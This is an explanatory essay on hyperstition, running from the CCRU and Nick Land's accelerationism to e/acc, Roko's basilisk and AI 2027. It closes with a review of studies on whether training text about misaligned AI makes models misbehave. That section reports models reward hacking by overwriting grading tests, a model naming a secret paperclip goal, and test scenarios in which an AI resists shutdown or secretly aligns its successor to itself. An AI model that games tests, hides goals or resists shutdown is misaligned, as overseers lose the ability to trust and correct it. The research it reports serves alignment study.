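# Hyperstition: self-fulfilling fictions and the debate over stories about AI

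## What the CCRU meant by hyperstition

A hyperstition is a fiction or idea that helps to bring about the thing it describes. The word comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of theorists that formed around Sadie Plant, a writer on digital culture, and the philosopher Nick Land at Warwick University in England in the 1990s. People who argue about artificial intelligence now use the word for two claims that are easy to confuse.

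Two claims describe how stories about AI could come true. The first, the human route, is that the stories change what their readers believe, fund and build, so engineers end up making something like the machine in the story. The second, the training route, is that a language model learns from text how AIs behave, so if much of that text shows AIs lying and resisting shutdown, the model may learn to do the same. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. It could happen even if no one ever believed the stories.

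The training route depends on how developers make a language model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. It learns grammar and facts this way, and also how characters behave, because predicting the next line of a story about a rogue computer means predicting what a rogue computer would do. In post-training, developers use example answers, human preferences and rewards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. Most stories about AI come in during pretraining, and researchers have to measure how much of their influence survives post-training.

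The CCRU's members were writing about markets, the early internet and horror fiction. They had neither claim in mind, and they meant something stranger by hyperstition.

### The group and its word

According to the music journalist Simon Reynolds's *Renegade Academia* (1998), the CCRU began in October 1995 as a research unit for Plant, whom Warwick had just recruited from Birmingham. Plant left early in 1997 to write books. Land took over, and the group soon moved to a flat in nearby Leamington Spa. By then, according to one of the CCRU's own communiqués, Warwick's official line was that the group "does not, has not, and will never exist".

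The members read the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari alongside cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories and cyberpunk novels. They wanted their prose to affect readers the way jungle, a fast breakbeat dance music, affected a crowd. Professor Barker, an invented academic whom they credited with much of their theory, illustrates their method. When Reynolds asked about him, Land said "we'd be a bit reluctant to say imaginary now, wouldn't we?", and added that the group had learned more from Barker than from its real teachers.

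The group's shortest definition of hyperstition, which it called a loose one, is "fictions that make themselves real". It appears in the CCRU's *Lemurian Time War*, an essay on the novelist William Burroughs. A longer formula has four parts, which O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, takes from the CCRU's website:

1. "Element of effective culture that makes itself real." Culture here is a cause of events as well as a commentary on them.
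2. "Fictional quantity functional as a time-travelling device." A picture of the future acts on the present, as if the future had sent it back to arrange its own arrival.
3. "Coincidence intensifier." Events start to match the story in ways that look arranged. O'Sullivan treats this as a side effect of the time loop.
4. "Call to the Old Ones." The Old Ones are Lovecraft's ancient, inhuman gods. The CCRU's *Glossary* turns them into microbial powers that come back, half a billion years after oxygen poisoned their world, to retake the earth.

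The plainest account came a decade later, when Delphi Carstens, then writing a thesis on the subject, asked Land for a version that an academic supervisor could follow. In the interview, which Carstens (2009) published as *Hyperstition*, Land called hyperstition "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". In positive feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause, as when a microphone picks up the loudspeaker it feeds. In negative feedback, a system corrects itself, as when a thermostat turns off the boiler once the room is warm. Plant and Land had been praising runaway positive feedback since a joint essay of 1992. In Land's circuit, an idea changes what people do, what they do changes the world, and the changed world makes the idea more credible to the next person who encounters it. On this account, a hyperstition differs from a superstition, which is just a false belief,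 because it works "causally to bring about" its own reality.

Sources disagree about when the word appeared. Carstens's essay *Hyperstition* (2010), which shares its title with the interview, takes the four-part formula from a publication called the *Catacomic* and dates it to 1995, and later reference works repeat the year. That looks too early. The CCRU had barely formed by the end of 1995, and Reynolds's long 1998 profile never uses the word. O'Sullivan copied the formula from a web page for Syzygy, an event that the CCRU places in the same year as *Digital Hyperstition*, a special issue of its journal. A reprint, CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024), dates that issue to spring 1999. Members may well have been using the word among themselves for years, but 1999 is the safer date for the formula.

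It is also unclear how the word was formed. Carstens derives it from "hyper" and "superstition". Avanessian and Hennig, in *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, derive it from "hype" and "superstition", which suits their emphasis on the fast circulation of ideas. Martel (2021), in *The Hegemony of Hyperstition*, a Chicago dissertation, reports another story in which someone joined "hyper" directly to "stition", with only a punning reference to superstition, and concludes that there is no real evidence either way.

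### A text that causes its own writing

*Lemurian Time War* shows how the CCRU used the idea. It is written as a report on an informant, "William Kaye", whom the CCRU says it met once, in March 1999. The magazine *Omni* did publish a story by Burroughs called *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar* in 1987. Kaye claims that decades earlier a private library in New York held an old illustrated copy of it, handwritten by Captain Mission, a pirate of around 1700. According to Kaye, Burroughs came across this copy in December 1958, fell into a brief trance and "remembered" writing the story as an old man. In this account, Burroughs could write the story in 1987 because he had read it in 1958, and he could read it in 1958 because he was going to write it, so nobody ever made it up.

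The CCRU poses as a sceptic throughout. It reports finding no sample of Mission's handwriting and no evidence that Burroughs visited the United States that winter, and it calls much of Kaye's tale "extremely implausible". It mixes real details (the magazine, Burroughs's love of lemurs, his experiments with cutting up texts) with invented ones, so a reader who checks the story will find that some of it is true. The CCRU also invents a history for the word "hyperstition", crediting it in the essay to the Cthulhu Club, a Lovecraft reading group that the CCRU's glossary dates to 1949. According to the CCRU's archive list, Pluto Press printed the essay in a 2004 book on Burroughs.

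Two phrases in the essay summarize most of the theory: "degrees of realization" and "nothing is true". Kaye says practitioners of hyperstition care a great deal about how far a thing has moved from possible to actual. A new city that exists only as a drawing is less real than one with investors, which is less real than one with drains. This concern separates the CCRU from the postmodern theory it is often grouped with. In the essay's version of postmodernism, the line between real and unreal does not matter, and "nothing is real". The CCRU's slogan, "nothing is true", is borrowed from Burroughs and means that there is no single authorised account of reality and that several accounts are competing to become the actual one. Land made the same point to Carstens, saying that a hyperstitional object is sensitive to what people say about it but cannot be reduced to what they say.

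The second phrase is "positive unbelief", which means using a fiction without believing it. The essay contrasts it with what Burroughs called the One God Universe, a ruling story that works only while people believe it and fail to notice that it is a story. The practitioner holds every such story provisionally, in order to act. An everyday example is a trader who buys a coin she thinks is worthless because she expects other people to buy it tomorrow. Her purchase pushes up the price just as a believer's would.

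### Memes, hype and Merton's bank

Carstens compares hyperstitions to memes, Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture that spread by copying, and says that hyperstitions are a narrower class. A catchy tune is a successful meme if enough people hum it, but it is not a hyperstition, because it makes no claim that the humming could make true.

Hype is closer to hyperstition. The CCRU described itself as turning into "a rumour mill, an agency of cyber-hype", and insisted that hype is never just an illusion, because it immediately sets off feedback in the world. But hype can raise a company's share price even if the promised product never ships, and under the short definition it is a hyperstition only if the product arrives.

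Of the ideas related to hyperstition, the self-fulfilling prophecy is the hardest to distinguish from it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in 1948 for a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. He illustrated it with an invented story about a sound bank in 1932. Everyday Sociology Blog's *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (2019) recounts how an unusually large crowd turns up one day, people take it as a sign of trouble, and the bank collapses because they withdraw their savings. Merton called what follows a "reign of error", since people then take the collapse as proof that the rumour was right all along. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination and that later scholars have rediscovered it several times under new names.

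Land's description of hyperstition as "the experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies" comes close to making it another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy, though his attitude differs from Merton's. Merton starts from a false statement that somebody believes and regards the outcome as an error, whereas the CCRU starts from a fiction that nobody need have asserted and wants to build more of them. *Hyperstitions and Cognitohazard*, in the magazine 421, proposes a deeper difference. It says that in a bank run the rumoured collapse causes a separate, real collapse, whereas a hyperstition reaches back through time and causes itself. Land does sometimes talk this way. He told Carstens that, seen from the side of the Old Ones, human minds are "mere incubators". But none of his examples needs anything to travel backwards in time, because the ideas people already have about the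 future are enough to explain them. Without the time travel, hyperstition is Merton's mechanism, widened to cover fiction and used deliberately.

The AI safety community uses the term in that reduced sense. *Hyperstitions*, an Alignment Forum entry by Morphism, last updated in December 2024, defines a hyperstition as "a self-fulfilling belief". It quotes two examples from the blogger Scott Alexander, a bank run and the claim that Dogecoin, a joke cryptocurrency, is a great short-term investment. This definition omits the CCRU's lemurs and no longer distinguishes hyperstition from Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

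The version of the entry on LessWrong, a sister forum, also puts the idea in logical notation. P is a hyperstition if □P → P, where □P means "P is believed". In other words, P is true whenever people believe it. By Löb's theorem, an idealised reasoner who accepts □P → P about its own beliefs will end up believing P. For example, if it is convinced that "this pill will relieve my pain" would come true if believed, it will come to believe that the pill will relieve its pain. But the formula is too broad as a definition. In ordinary logic an "if … then" statement holds whenever its second half is true, so □P → P also holds for "the sun will rise tomorrow", which doesn't depend on anyone's belief. The definition needs a further condition about what would happen without the belief.

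### Would it have happened anyway?

In a toy model with invented numbers, acting on a story (buying the coin, joining the movement, building for the new network) pays off only if at least 30% of people are doing it. Each month everyone looks at last month's share. If it was above 30%, half of those holding back join in, and if it was below, half of those taking part give up.

If 20% of people act on the story at first, the share falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and the story dies out. If 40% do, the share rises to 70%, then 85%, then 92.5%. This can happen even when the two crowds are equally sincere and the story is identical. Positive unbelief is no obstacle, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether people believe the story literally. Above the tipping point, acting on it makes sense even for someone who thinks it is nonsense. The same is true of Merton's depositors. Once enough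 of them are in the queue, it makes sense for a customer to join even if they know the bank was sound yesterday.

If the story raised the share of people acting from 20% to 40%, it led nearly everyone to act when otherwise nothing would have come of it. If it raised the share from 5% to 20%, it was popular but failed to bring about the outcome. If 35% of people would have acted for their own reasons, the outcome was coming anyway, though the story may have sped it up. Someone who sees only a famous story and a world that matches it cannot tell the first case from the last. The test for any claimed hyperstition is therefore whether the outcome would have come without the story. Often the useful answer is partial, because the story may have changed the outcome's date or form without being necessary for it.

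Land's first example is cyberspace. The word comes from William Gibson's science fiction of the 1980s, and Land says that the fictional idea "contributed to the influx of investment" that rapidly made it real. Land is right to claim only a contribution. The American military's ARPANET was linking computers more than a decade before Gibson wrote, and the practical reasons for connecting machines did not depend on novels, so it seems almost certain that some global network would exist without him. The fiction plausibly gave investors a picture of what they were funding and made them bolder, so it may have affected the pace and style of the internet's development in the 1990s.

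Jerusalem is the better example. Land argues that the monotheistic religions, by treating it as a holy city with a special place in world history, ensured the cultural and political investment that makes the claim true. Without that belief, it is hard to see what would have drawn pilgrims, armies and diplomats to that hill town for so many centuries. But the example passes the test for only part of the claim. People's behaviour can make it true that the city will matter enormously to history, but it has no bearing on whether God chose the city.

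Land's examples have an obvious weakness: he picked them after they had worked. Science fiction anticipated cyberspace, but it also described many machines that nobody built. *Lemurian Time War* itself includes a fiction that failed to become real. Lemuria began as a scientific conjecture, a sunken continent that the zoologist Philip Sclater named to explain similar fossils and species in Africa and South Asia. The biologist Ernst Haeckel promoted it as the cradle of humanity, and occultists from Helena Blavatsky onward wrote it into their histories of the world. Despite this support, belief could not create a continent, and plate tectonics later explained the evidence without one.

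The CCRU did commit itself in advance once, in 1999, when it was spreading hype about Y2K, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. It wrote that even if "not one computer" malfunctioned, the bug had already been a disaster for capitalism because of the cost of preparing for it. This is partly right, since the spending was real and fear drove it. But it is worthless as a test of the theory, because the group had arranged to be right whatever happened. The CCRU also overlooked the possibility that predictions of a crash may have helped prevent one, if they frightened managers into making repairs that stopped their systems from failing.

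Martel, who is sympathetic, calls the theory "underdeveloped" and attributes both its power and its weakness to the fact that everything counts as an example. Martel also gives the best reply, which is that the idea is simple enough to supply useful models for many things that other theories treat separately, from financial confidence to religious cities. One can add that nobody rejects the concept of a bank run because most rumours about banks come to nothing. This defends hyperstition as the name of a mechanism to look for case by case, but it does less to defend hyperstition as a theory, which ought to give some idea beforehand of which fictions will come true. Land told Carstens that hyperstition works under "favorable" circumstances "whose exact nature requires further investigation". The toy model suggests one such circumstance, that the outcome must depend on how many people act as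 if the story were true. This is enough to separate Dogecoin from Lemuria, but not to predict which coin will be the next Dogecoin and which will join the thousands that nobody bought.

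## Accelerationist readings of AI and their critics

AI research meets the condition that the toy model suggested, because whether and when a more capable machine arrives depends partly on how many people put money and years of work into it before it exists. Nick Land was making a wilder version of this argument in 1994. "Meltdown", a talk he gave at Warwick that spring, begins with the earth "captured by a technocapital singularity". Land describes trade and technology speeding each other up until markets begin to manufacture intelligence, while "politics modernizes, upgrades paranoia, and tries to get a grip". According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), reprinted from The New Yorker, most of the audience was worn out from a rave the night before, and few could follow him.

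The critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" in 2008 for Land's picture of capitalism as an unstoppable force. The word now covers left-wing and right-wing views that people should speed up capitalism's technological and economic processes.

### The argument without time travel

Land has never laid the argument out in steps, but his interviews supply them:

1. Capitalism runs on expectations, since people invest now for the sake of what they think will exist later.
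2. Expectations about machine intelligence draw in money and effort.
3. The money and effort make machine intelligence arrive, or arrive sooner.

So the imagined machine helps to build the real one.

The claim about capitalism is the least controversial. Avanessian and Hennig quote Land as saying that capitalist economics is "extremely sensitive to hyperstition", because confidence stimulates it. Most central bankers would agree that confidence affects the economy.

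The best text for the claim about machine intelligence is Land's interview with Bauer and Tomažin (2017), *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*. Land said that every scientist has an implicit science fiction, a default picture of the world in five years' time, usually borrowed from a novelist. He was fond of Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who predicts a gigantic war over godlike machines. Land thought such scenarios stimulate the process even when people respond by trying to protect themselves.

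The history of the AI companies gives this some support. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to provoke a critic, but as one of OpenAI's founders he should know. As for the money, Kritik Bakış attributes almost 40% of American economic growth as of 2025 to the AI build-out.

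The step from money to machines is the weakest. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, which alarmed the United States and Britain into starting their own programmes. Expectation, money and an international race did not produce the reasoning machines. Spending on neural networks has since produced results that spending on those logic machines never did, because of differences in the technology that no story could have created.

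The Japanese case is consistent with Land's account. He told Bauer and Tomažin that a hyperstition is an experiment, which "makes itself real, if it works", and that debate cannot settle in advance whether it will. He did suggest that the fictions that succeed are those whose origin nobody can trace, and he thought that a clear individual author cripples an idea from the start. His own favourite example, cyberspace, counts against this, since William Gibson is well known to have invented it.

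### The future as a cause

Land also makes a much stronger claim, that the future acts on the present. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* quotes his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", which describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Land seems to mean this literally, not as a metaphor borrowed from the *Terminator* films. When Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, asked whether the CCRU's lemurs were allegories, Land answered "They're not metaphors" and accepted "time-traveling AIs from the future" as roughly the idea. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on his theory of time, attributes two claims to him, that the future is as fully given as the past and that it can interfere with the present. Land's evidence is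 largely coincidence, which he told Carstens reveals "an alien order of time".

The investment argument doesn't require a future machine to influence the past, and neither do Land's examples of cyberspace and Jerusalem. Japan's planners worked hard for a machine that never existed, so it can't have caused their efforts. Most of what makes Land alarming does require that influence, namely his claims that the outcome is certain, that history has a destination that isn't for us, and that people can now exercise agency only by "cooperating with it rather than resisting it".

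The two claims also conflict. If AI is coming whatever anyone imagines, the stories made no difference and were never hyperstitions. Land seems aware of the difficulty. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he told Lê that capitalism "has already taken the future and is flowing back to us", but he also recalled years of "neoreactionary despair", when he thought politics was destroying capitalism. Neoreaction is the anti-democratic blogging movement that he joined in the 2010s. He compared his position to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything and believers still have to act, but he granted that Calvinists never resolved this problem, so the comparison doesn't resolve his.

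Land has a better argument for inevitability that doesn't depend on time travel. He told Lê that capitalism exploits coordination problems. The city states of northern Italy could not agree on what they wanted, so a military engineer could take an invention from one to the next, and a city that rejected it risked having it used against it in war. The same reasoning is a familiar explanation for why no AI laboratory slows down. But it makes the outcome likely but not certain, because rivals sometimes agree and states sometimes suppress new developments. Land himself says the Chinese were for a long time "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening".

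### Land on language models

Land can point to one real success. In "Meltdown" he was already praising "connectionist" AI, meaning networks that learn from data, over its top-down competitors. He told Compact that large language models are a triumph for liberal, decentralised technology, because developers train them instead of programming them and no one knows what is going on inside. He is half right. The computation inside a model is decentralised, spread over billions of numbers with no central controller. But control of the model is concentrated in a few companies, which own the data centres, choose the training data and can switch the model off.

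Land now thinks that the neoreactionary despair was a bit overstated, and he gives language models as the reason. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes him saying that they do "stunningly well" at "all the squishy stuff", such as comforting people, which most of us had expected machines to be bad at. This is an odd sequel to the most famous line of Land's "Meltdown", "Nothing human makes it out of the near future", since the models learned these skills from an enormous amount of human writing.

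Land's other forecasts have been less accurate. In 1995 he told The Guardian that a really big upheaval was coming in 1996. After Donald Trump's return to office, which did not fit his low opinion of electoral politics, he admitted to Compact that "This isn't the near future that I was seeing". In early 2026 he attended a party in San Francisco where many of the young guests worked for AI companies, and he agreed there with the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin that nobody knew where things were going. The musician Grimes told him at the party that she felt an urge to make it stop. According to Kritik Bakış, Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful. He set no deadline for that prediction, so it is hard to see what could count against it.

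### Choosing better fictions

In "Escape Velocities", a 2013 essay that Simon O'Sullivan quotes at length, Alex Williams argued that if imagined futures attract the effort that builds them, the left could try supplying some. He complained that people had come to equate being modern with privatisation and markets. He wanted "powerful visions" that would give shape to a vague existing desire for something after capitalism, and he borrowed the CCRU's word hyperstition for stories that could do this.

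Avanessian and Hennig try to say which fictions deserve support. They separate reactionary hyperstitions, which spread fear and panic, from emancipatory ones, which build confidence and cohesion. They drop Land's preference for anonymity, arguing that a hyperstition may, for ethical reasons, need a person behind it. They consider a hyperstition progressive only if it changes who gets to speak and through which channels, and doesn't merely install a new doctrine with new masters.

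Avanessian and Hennig take their main example from McKenzie Wark, who imagined a "Carbon Liberation Front", a mock guerrilla movement that wants to free carbon from underground. The fiction presents climate change as an enemy's plan, and readers who imagine the Front's victory can work back to what they should be doing now. Avanessian and Hennig confuse climate change with the destruction of the ozone layer, which carbon emissions do not cause. The example also relies on alarm, which is hard to reconcile with their own distinction, although fear can be useful, as it may have been before Y2K.

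Simon O'Sullivan worries instead that left accelerationism kept the feedback loop but dropped the myth. Land's essays feature Terminators, Lovecraft and capital as a monster, while left accelerationism offers a rational programme. O'Sullivan understands the left's caution, because myth so often serves the reactionary right, but he thinks Land still wins readers through an emotional force that argument alone lacks. Land told Bauer and Tomažin that left accelerationism is a "managerial command-control response" and doubted that its planners could outpace markets.

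Style and speed may matter less than whether early supporters gain anything. An early investor in AI holds shares and profits as others follow, while an early supporter of a post-capitalist future may get nothing until most other people have joined. The left's fiction therefore starts further below the tipping point, however good it is. Trade unions and churches avoided this problem by giving members immediate benefits, such as strike pay or a decent burial. Williams's visions and Wark's joke offer no such benefits.

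### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared in Silicon Valley in 2022 as a campaign against political and moral checks on technology. Its name parodies effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on the dangers of AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos", and his fellow founders drew more on thermodynamics than on Land, claiming that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy. In their early notes, though, they professed no particular loyalty to biological life, which is in the spirit of Land.

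The investor Marc Andreessen agrees with Land less than his praise suggests. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 credits Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine" and lists him among its patron saints. Andreessen adopts the upward spiral of markets and technology, and the hostility to anyone who would slow it, but not Land's view of where it leads. The manifesto insists that the machine works for people and may be the most pro-human thing there is, whereas Land expects nothing human to survive it, and d'Ancona notes that Land would firmly deny being an optimist. The manifesto also does not adopt Land's idea that the future acts on the past. It calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, which makes sense only if people direct it.

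The word hyperstition does not appear in the manifesto, though e/acc's followers use it freely online, often as a verb. Andreessen's refrain is "we believe", which is nearly the opposite of the CCRU's positive unbelief. As an attempt to raise confidence among investors and engineers, the manifesto fits the short definition well enough, but it probably changed little, because ChatGPT had come out eleven months earlier and investment was already arriving. It is also unclear how much of Land's thought the industry has absorbed. He told Compact that he had "no idea" and no regular contact with anyone in the industry. In October 2025, Andreessen's own firm was still introducing Land to its podcast audience in *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), an episode titled "Who Is Nick Land?" that also covered home batteries and the electricity grid.

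### The basilisk and AI 2027

Roko's basilisk looks like the purest case of a future machine compelling its own creation. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. That threat would give them a reason to help now. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which made the idea famous. Zoda (2021) devotes a thesis chapter to it under the label "Neoreactionary Hyperstition".

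In 2010, though, readers could be influenced only by their own guesses about what the machine would do, and those guesses were shaky. Once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change what they did before, so it would be wasted effort. Roko's argument therefore needed an unusual theory of rational choice, in which an agent should carry out a threat if being the sort of agent that does so would have benefited it. The argument also needed people to predict the machine well enough for the threat to influence them. The machine would have no reason to threaten someone who had resolved to ignore all such threats.

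The basilisk has the structure of a hyperstition, because the more people help build the machine, the more likely it becomes and the more frightening its threat is to everyone else. The story became famous, but far too few people acted on it to make it self-fulfilling. Nobody has shown that it drew a meaningful number of people into AI research, and salaries and curiosity explain well enough why people join the field.

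AI 2027 is harder to judge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. In it, an imaginary American company automates its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time to keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the scenario as a forecast and recommended neither course. That October, Land told Sobchak that even cautious people now talked about dates around 2027, and that time felt as if it was tightening.

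A warning about an AI race could speed up the race by convincing each side that the other is racing. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government could pause if AI began to get out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Similar reasoning leads to the scenario's bad ending. But Vance had told a summit in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out, that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In January, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The race was already under way, so Vance's remark is poor evidence that AI 2027 sped it up. The scenario may also have made some readers more cautious, and nobody has measured either effect.

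### Who gains from inevitability?

Noys, who named accelerationism, is its most persistent critic. His book *Malign Velocities* (2014) attacks the hope that pushing capitalism further will carry people beyond it, and he objects that accelerationists treat as thrilling what workers experience as exhaustion. His criticism applies to left accelerationism and to the CCRU, which by Land's own account still hoped to accelerate capitalism to its death. It largely doesn't apply to the later Land, who isn't looking for a way out of capitalism. In a line that d'Ancona quotes, Noys also points out the irony that a "cult of personality" grew up around Land, who wanted to dissolve the ego.

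Shuja Haider's essay "The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel" (2017) places the basilisk, Silicon Valley investors and Land's neoreactionary writing in a single political history. That history raises the question of whose expectations about machine intelligence draw in money. Land's preferred future includes an end to democracy and what he calls "race realism", so promoting it isn't neutral. A prediction's ugly origins don't make it false, as an accelerationist can point out, but they are a good reason to doubt that it came from outside human politics.

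Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim object to the idea of a process beyond human direction. As defenders of Enlightenment humanism, they hold that reason belongs to everyone and that people can use it to decide what technology is for. Reza Negarestani, who once wrote for the CCRU's successor website, makes a related complaint on less humanist grounds. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he says that politeness is complicity when a position "immunizes itself against reasons". Land's best answer is in his 2017 interview, where he sides with the philosopher Karl Popper. He says that science earns trust because it eliminates bad theories whatever anyone wants, and that markets do the same to businesses. This supports the investment argument quite well, since AI that doesn't work should eventually lose money. But by the same standard, Land should have abandoned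 his claim about an alien order of time long ago, because coincidences count as evidence for it and he names nothing that would count against it.

James O'Sullivan argues in "The Politics of Superintelligence", published in Noema in December 2025, that talk of inevitability serves those who profit from it. This would hardly trouble Land, who likes Bernard Mandeville's thesis that private vices produce public benefits. On that view, profiteering is how the process works. But accepting this weakens the case for inevitability. If companies have to keep persuading investors and governments that superintelligence is coming, then its arrival depends partly on whether people believe them, and people could stop believing.

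A sales pitch can be accurate, and AI has improved too quickly for anyone to dismiss the forecasts as just marketing. Land's example of the Italian cities is the harder problem for O'Sullivan. A government may know who profits from talk of inevitability and still keep funding the race because it fears what its rival will build.

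## Do stories about dangerous AI make models misbehave?

The human route depends on people who read about AI and act on what they read. The training route needs only a developer who puts the text into a training corpus. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in an essay of March 2025 that this could be enough to make models more dangerous. His argument has four premises:

1. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, or personas.
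2. Much of the text about AIs shows them deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power.
3. When developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it draws on that text to predict how the assistant would behave.
4. Post-training does not fully remove the effect.

If all four hold, the finished assistant is more likely to lie or resist shutdown than it would be if people had written about AI differently. Turner proposed this as a hypothesis for laboratories to test, and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying it is still "pretty hypothetical".

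The argument keeps the CCRU's loop. People write about hostile machines, and a model learns from the writing. If it then misbehaves, people write about that too, and the next model learns from the reports. Land told Carstens that a hyperstitional object is sensitive to what people say about it, which is literally true of a language model. But Turner's argument doesn't require time travel, because the text a model learns from exists before the model does. It also doesn't require anyone to believe the stories, since a screenwriter who thinks killer robots are silly can add as much to the corpus as a forecaster who fears them.

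### Models as imitators of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, is the fullest statement of the idea about personas. It proposes that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional villains and earlier chatbots, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each example of good behaviour in post-training is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

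Plain descriptions can provide the same kind of evidence. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Turner's argument depends on descriptions of how an AI behaves changing a model's behavior in this way.

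There is also some evidence that models draw on fictional AIs. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, ending with the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard goal of runaway AIs in thought experiments. Nothing in Anthropic's post-training would plausibly reward a wish for paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from text. But the researchers had already written that the model had a secret goal, so it only had to fill in a likely one. They also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express the same goal, which is better evidence for Turner's view but weak evidence about finished models.

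It is hard to say how much of the text about AI portrays it as hostile. The Terminator is famous, but the web also contains many product reviews and manuals. Researchers can avoid having to estimate the proportion by changing the training text and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

### Documents about cheating

Two months before Turner's essay, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend, for example by overwriting the test that grades a piece of code. The researchers used Claude to write two large sets of documents, one describing Claude as a model that always reward hacks when it can and the other as a model that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. The researchers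 then trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other and gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat.

In the largest model, the documents about cheating raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the opposite documents lowered it to 3.5%. In a Claude Haiku model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One of the other models showed no increase, and the researchers could not explain why.

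Ordinary post-training then removed most of the effect. Attempts to overwrite the grading test fell to roughly zero after every realistic form of post-training, but milder habits, such as telling users what they wanted to hear about politics, sometimes persisted. Hu and colleagues warned that their set-up was artificial, because they had added up to 150 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) about one habit of one named model at the end of pretraining.

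One of their additional experiments is less reassuring. They took models that rarely reasoned about reward after post-training and trained them further in a toy environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those previously trained on the documents about cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Such documents can therefore change how a model responds to later training, even when they have little visible effect after post-training.

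### Four training mixes

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to testing Turner's hypothesis by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a closing stage called midtraining. The researchers trained a baseline model on ordinary text and filtered out text about AI for a second. They gave two more models the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included mock research papers, news articles and passages of science fiction.

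The test had 4,174 questions, each putting the model in the position of an AI choosing between two actions. In one question, based on a passage in AI 2027, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned option always brings some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, showing AIs in similar situations. They based the other 1,503 questions on textbook chapters and generated no documents for them, holding them out to test whether the models had learned anything general.

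The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. It includes two further models that received the bad documents only late in training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Held-out questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45 | 40 | 29 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 25 |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 19 |
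| Misaligned-AI documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 38 |
| Misaligned-AI documents in a short stage after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 39 |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 10 |

The good documents had by far the clearest effect. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% in situations the documents never covered. This is strong evidence that descriptions of AIs can change how a model answers questions about what an AI should do.

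The evidence that bad descriptions do harm is much weaker. When Tice and colleagues spread the bad documents throughout training, misaligned choices rose by only six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Choosing randomly between two options would give a score of about 50%, so 51% is close to chance.

Post-training then produced the opposite of what Turner's argument predicts. The model trained on bad documents throughout ended up at 19% on the held-out questions, ten points better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to steer away from it.

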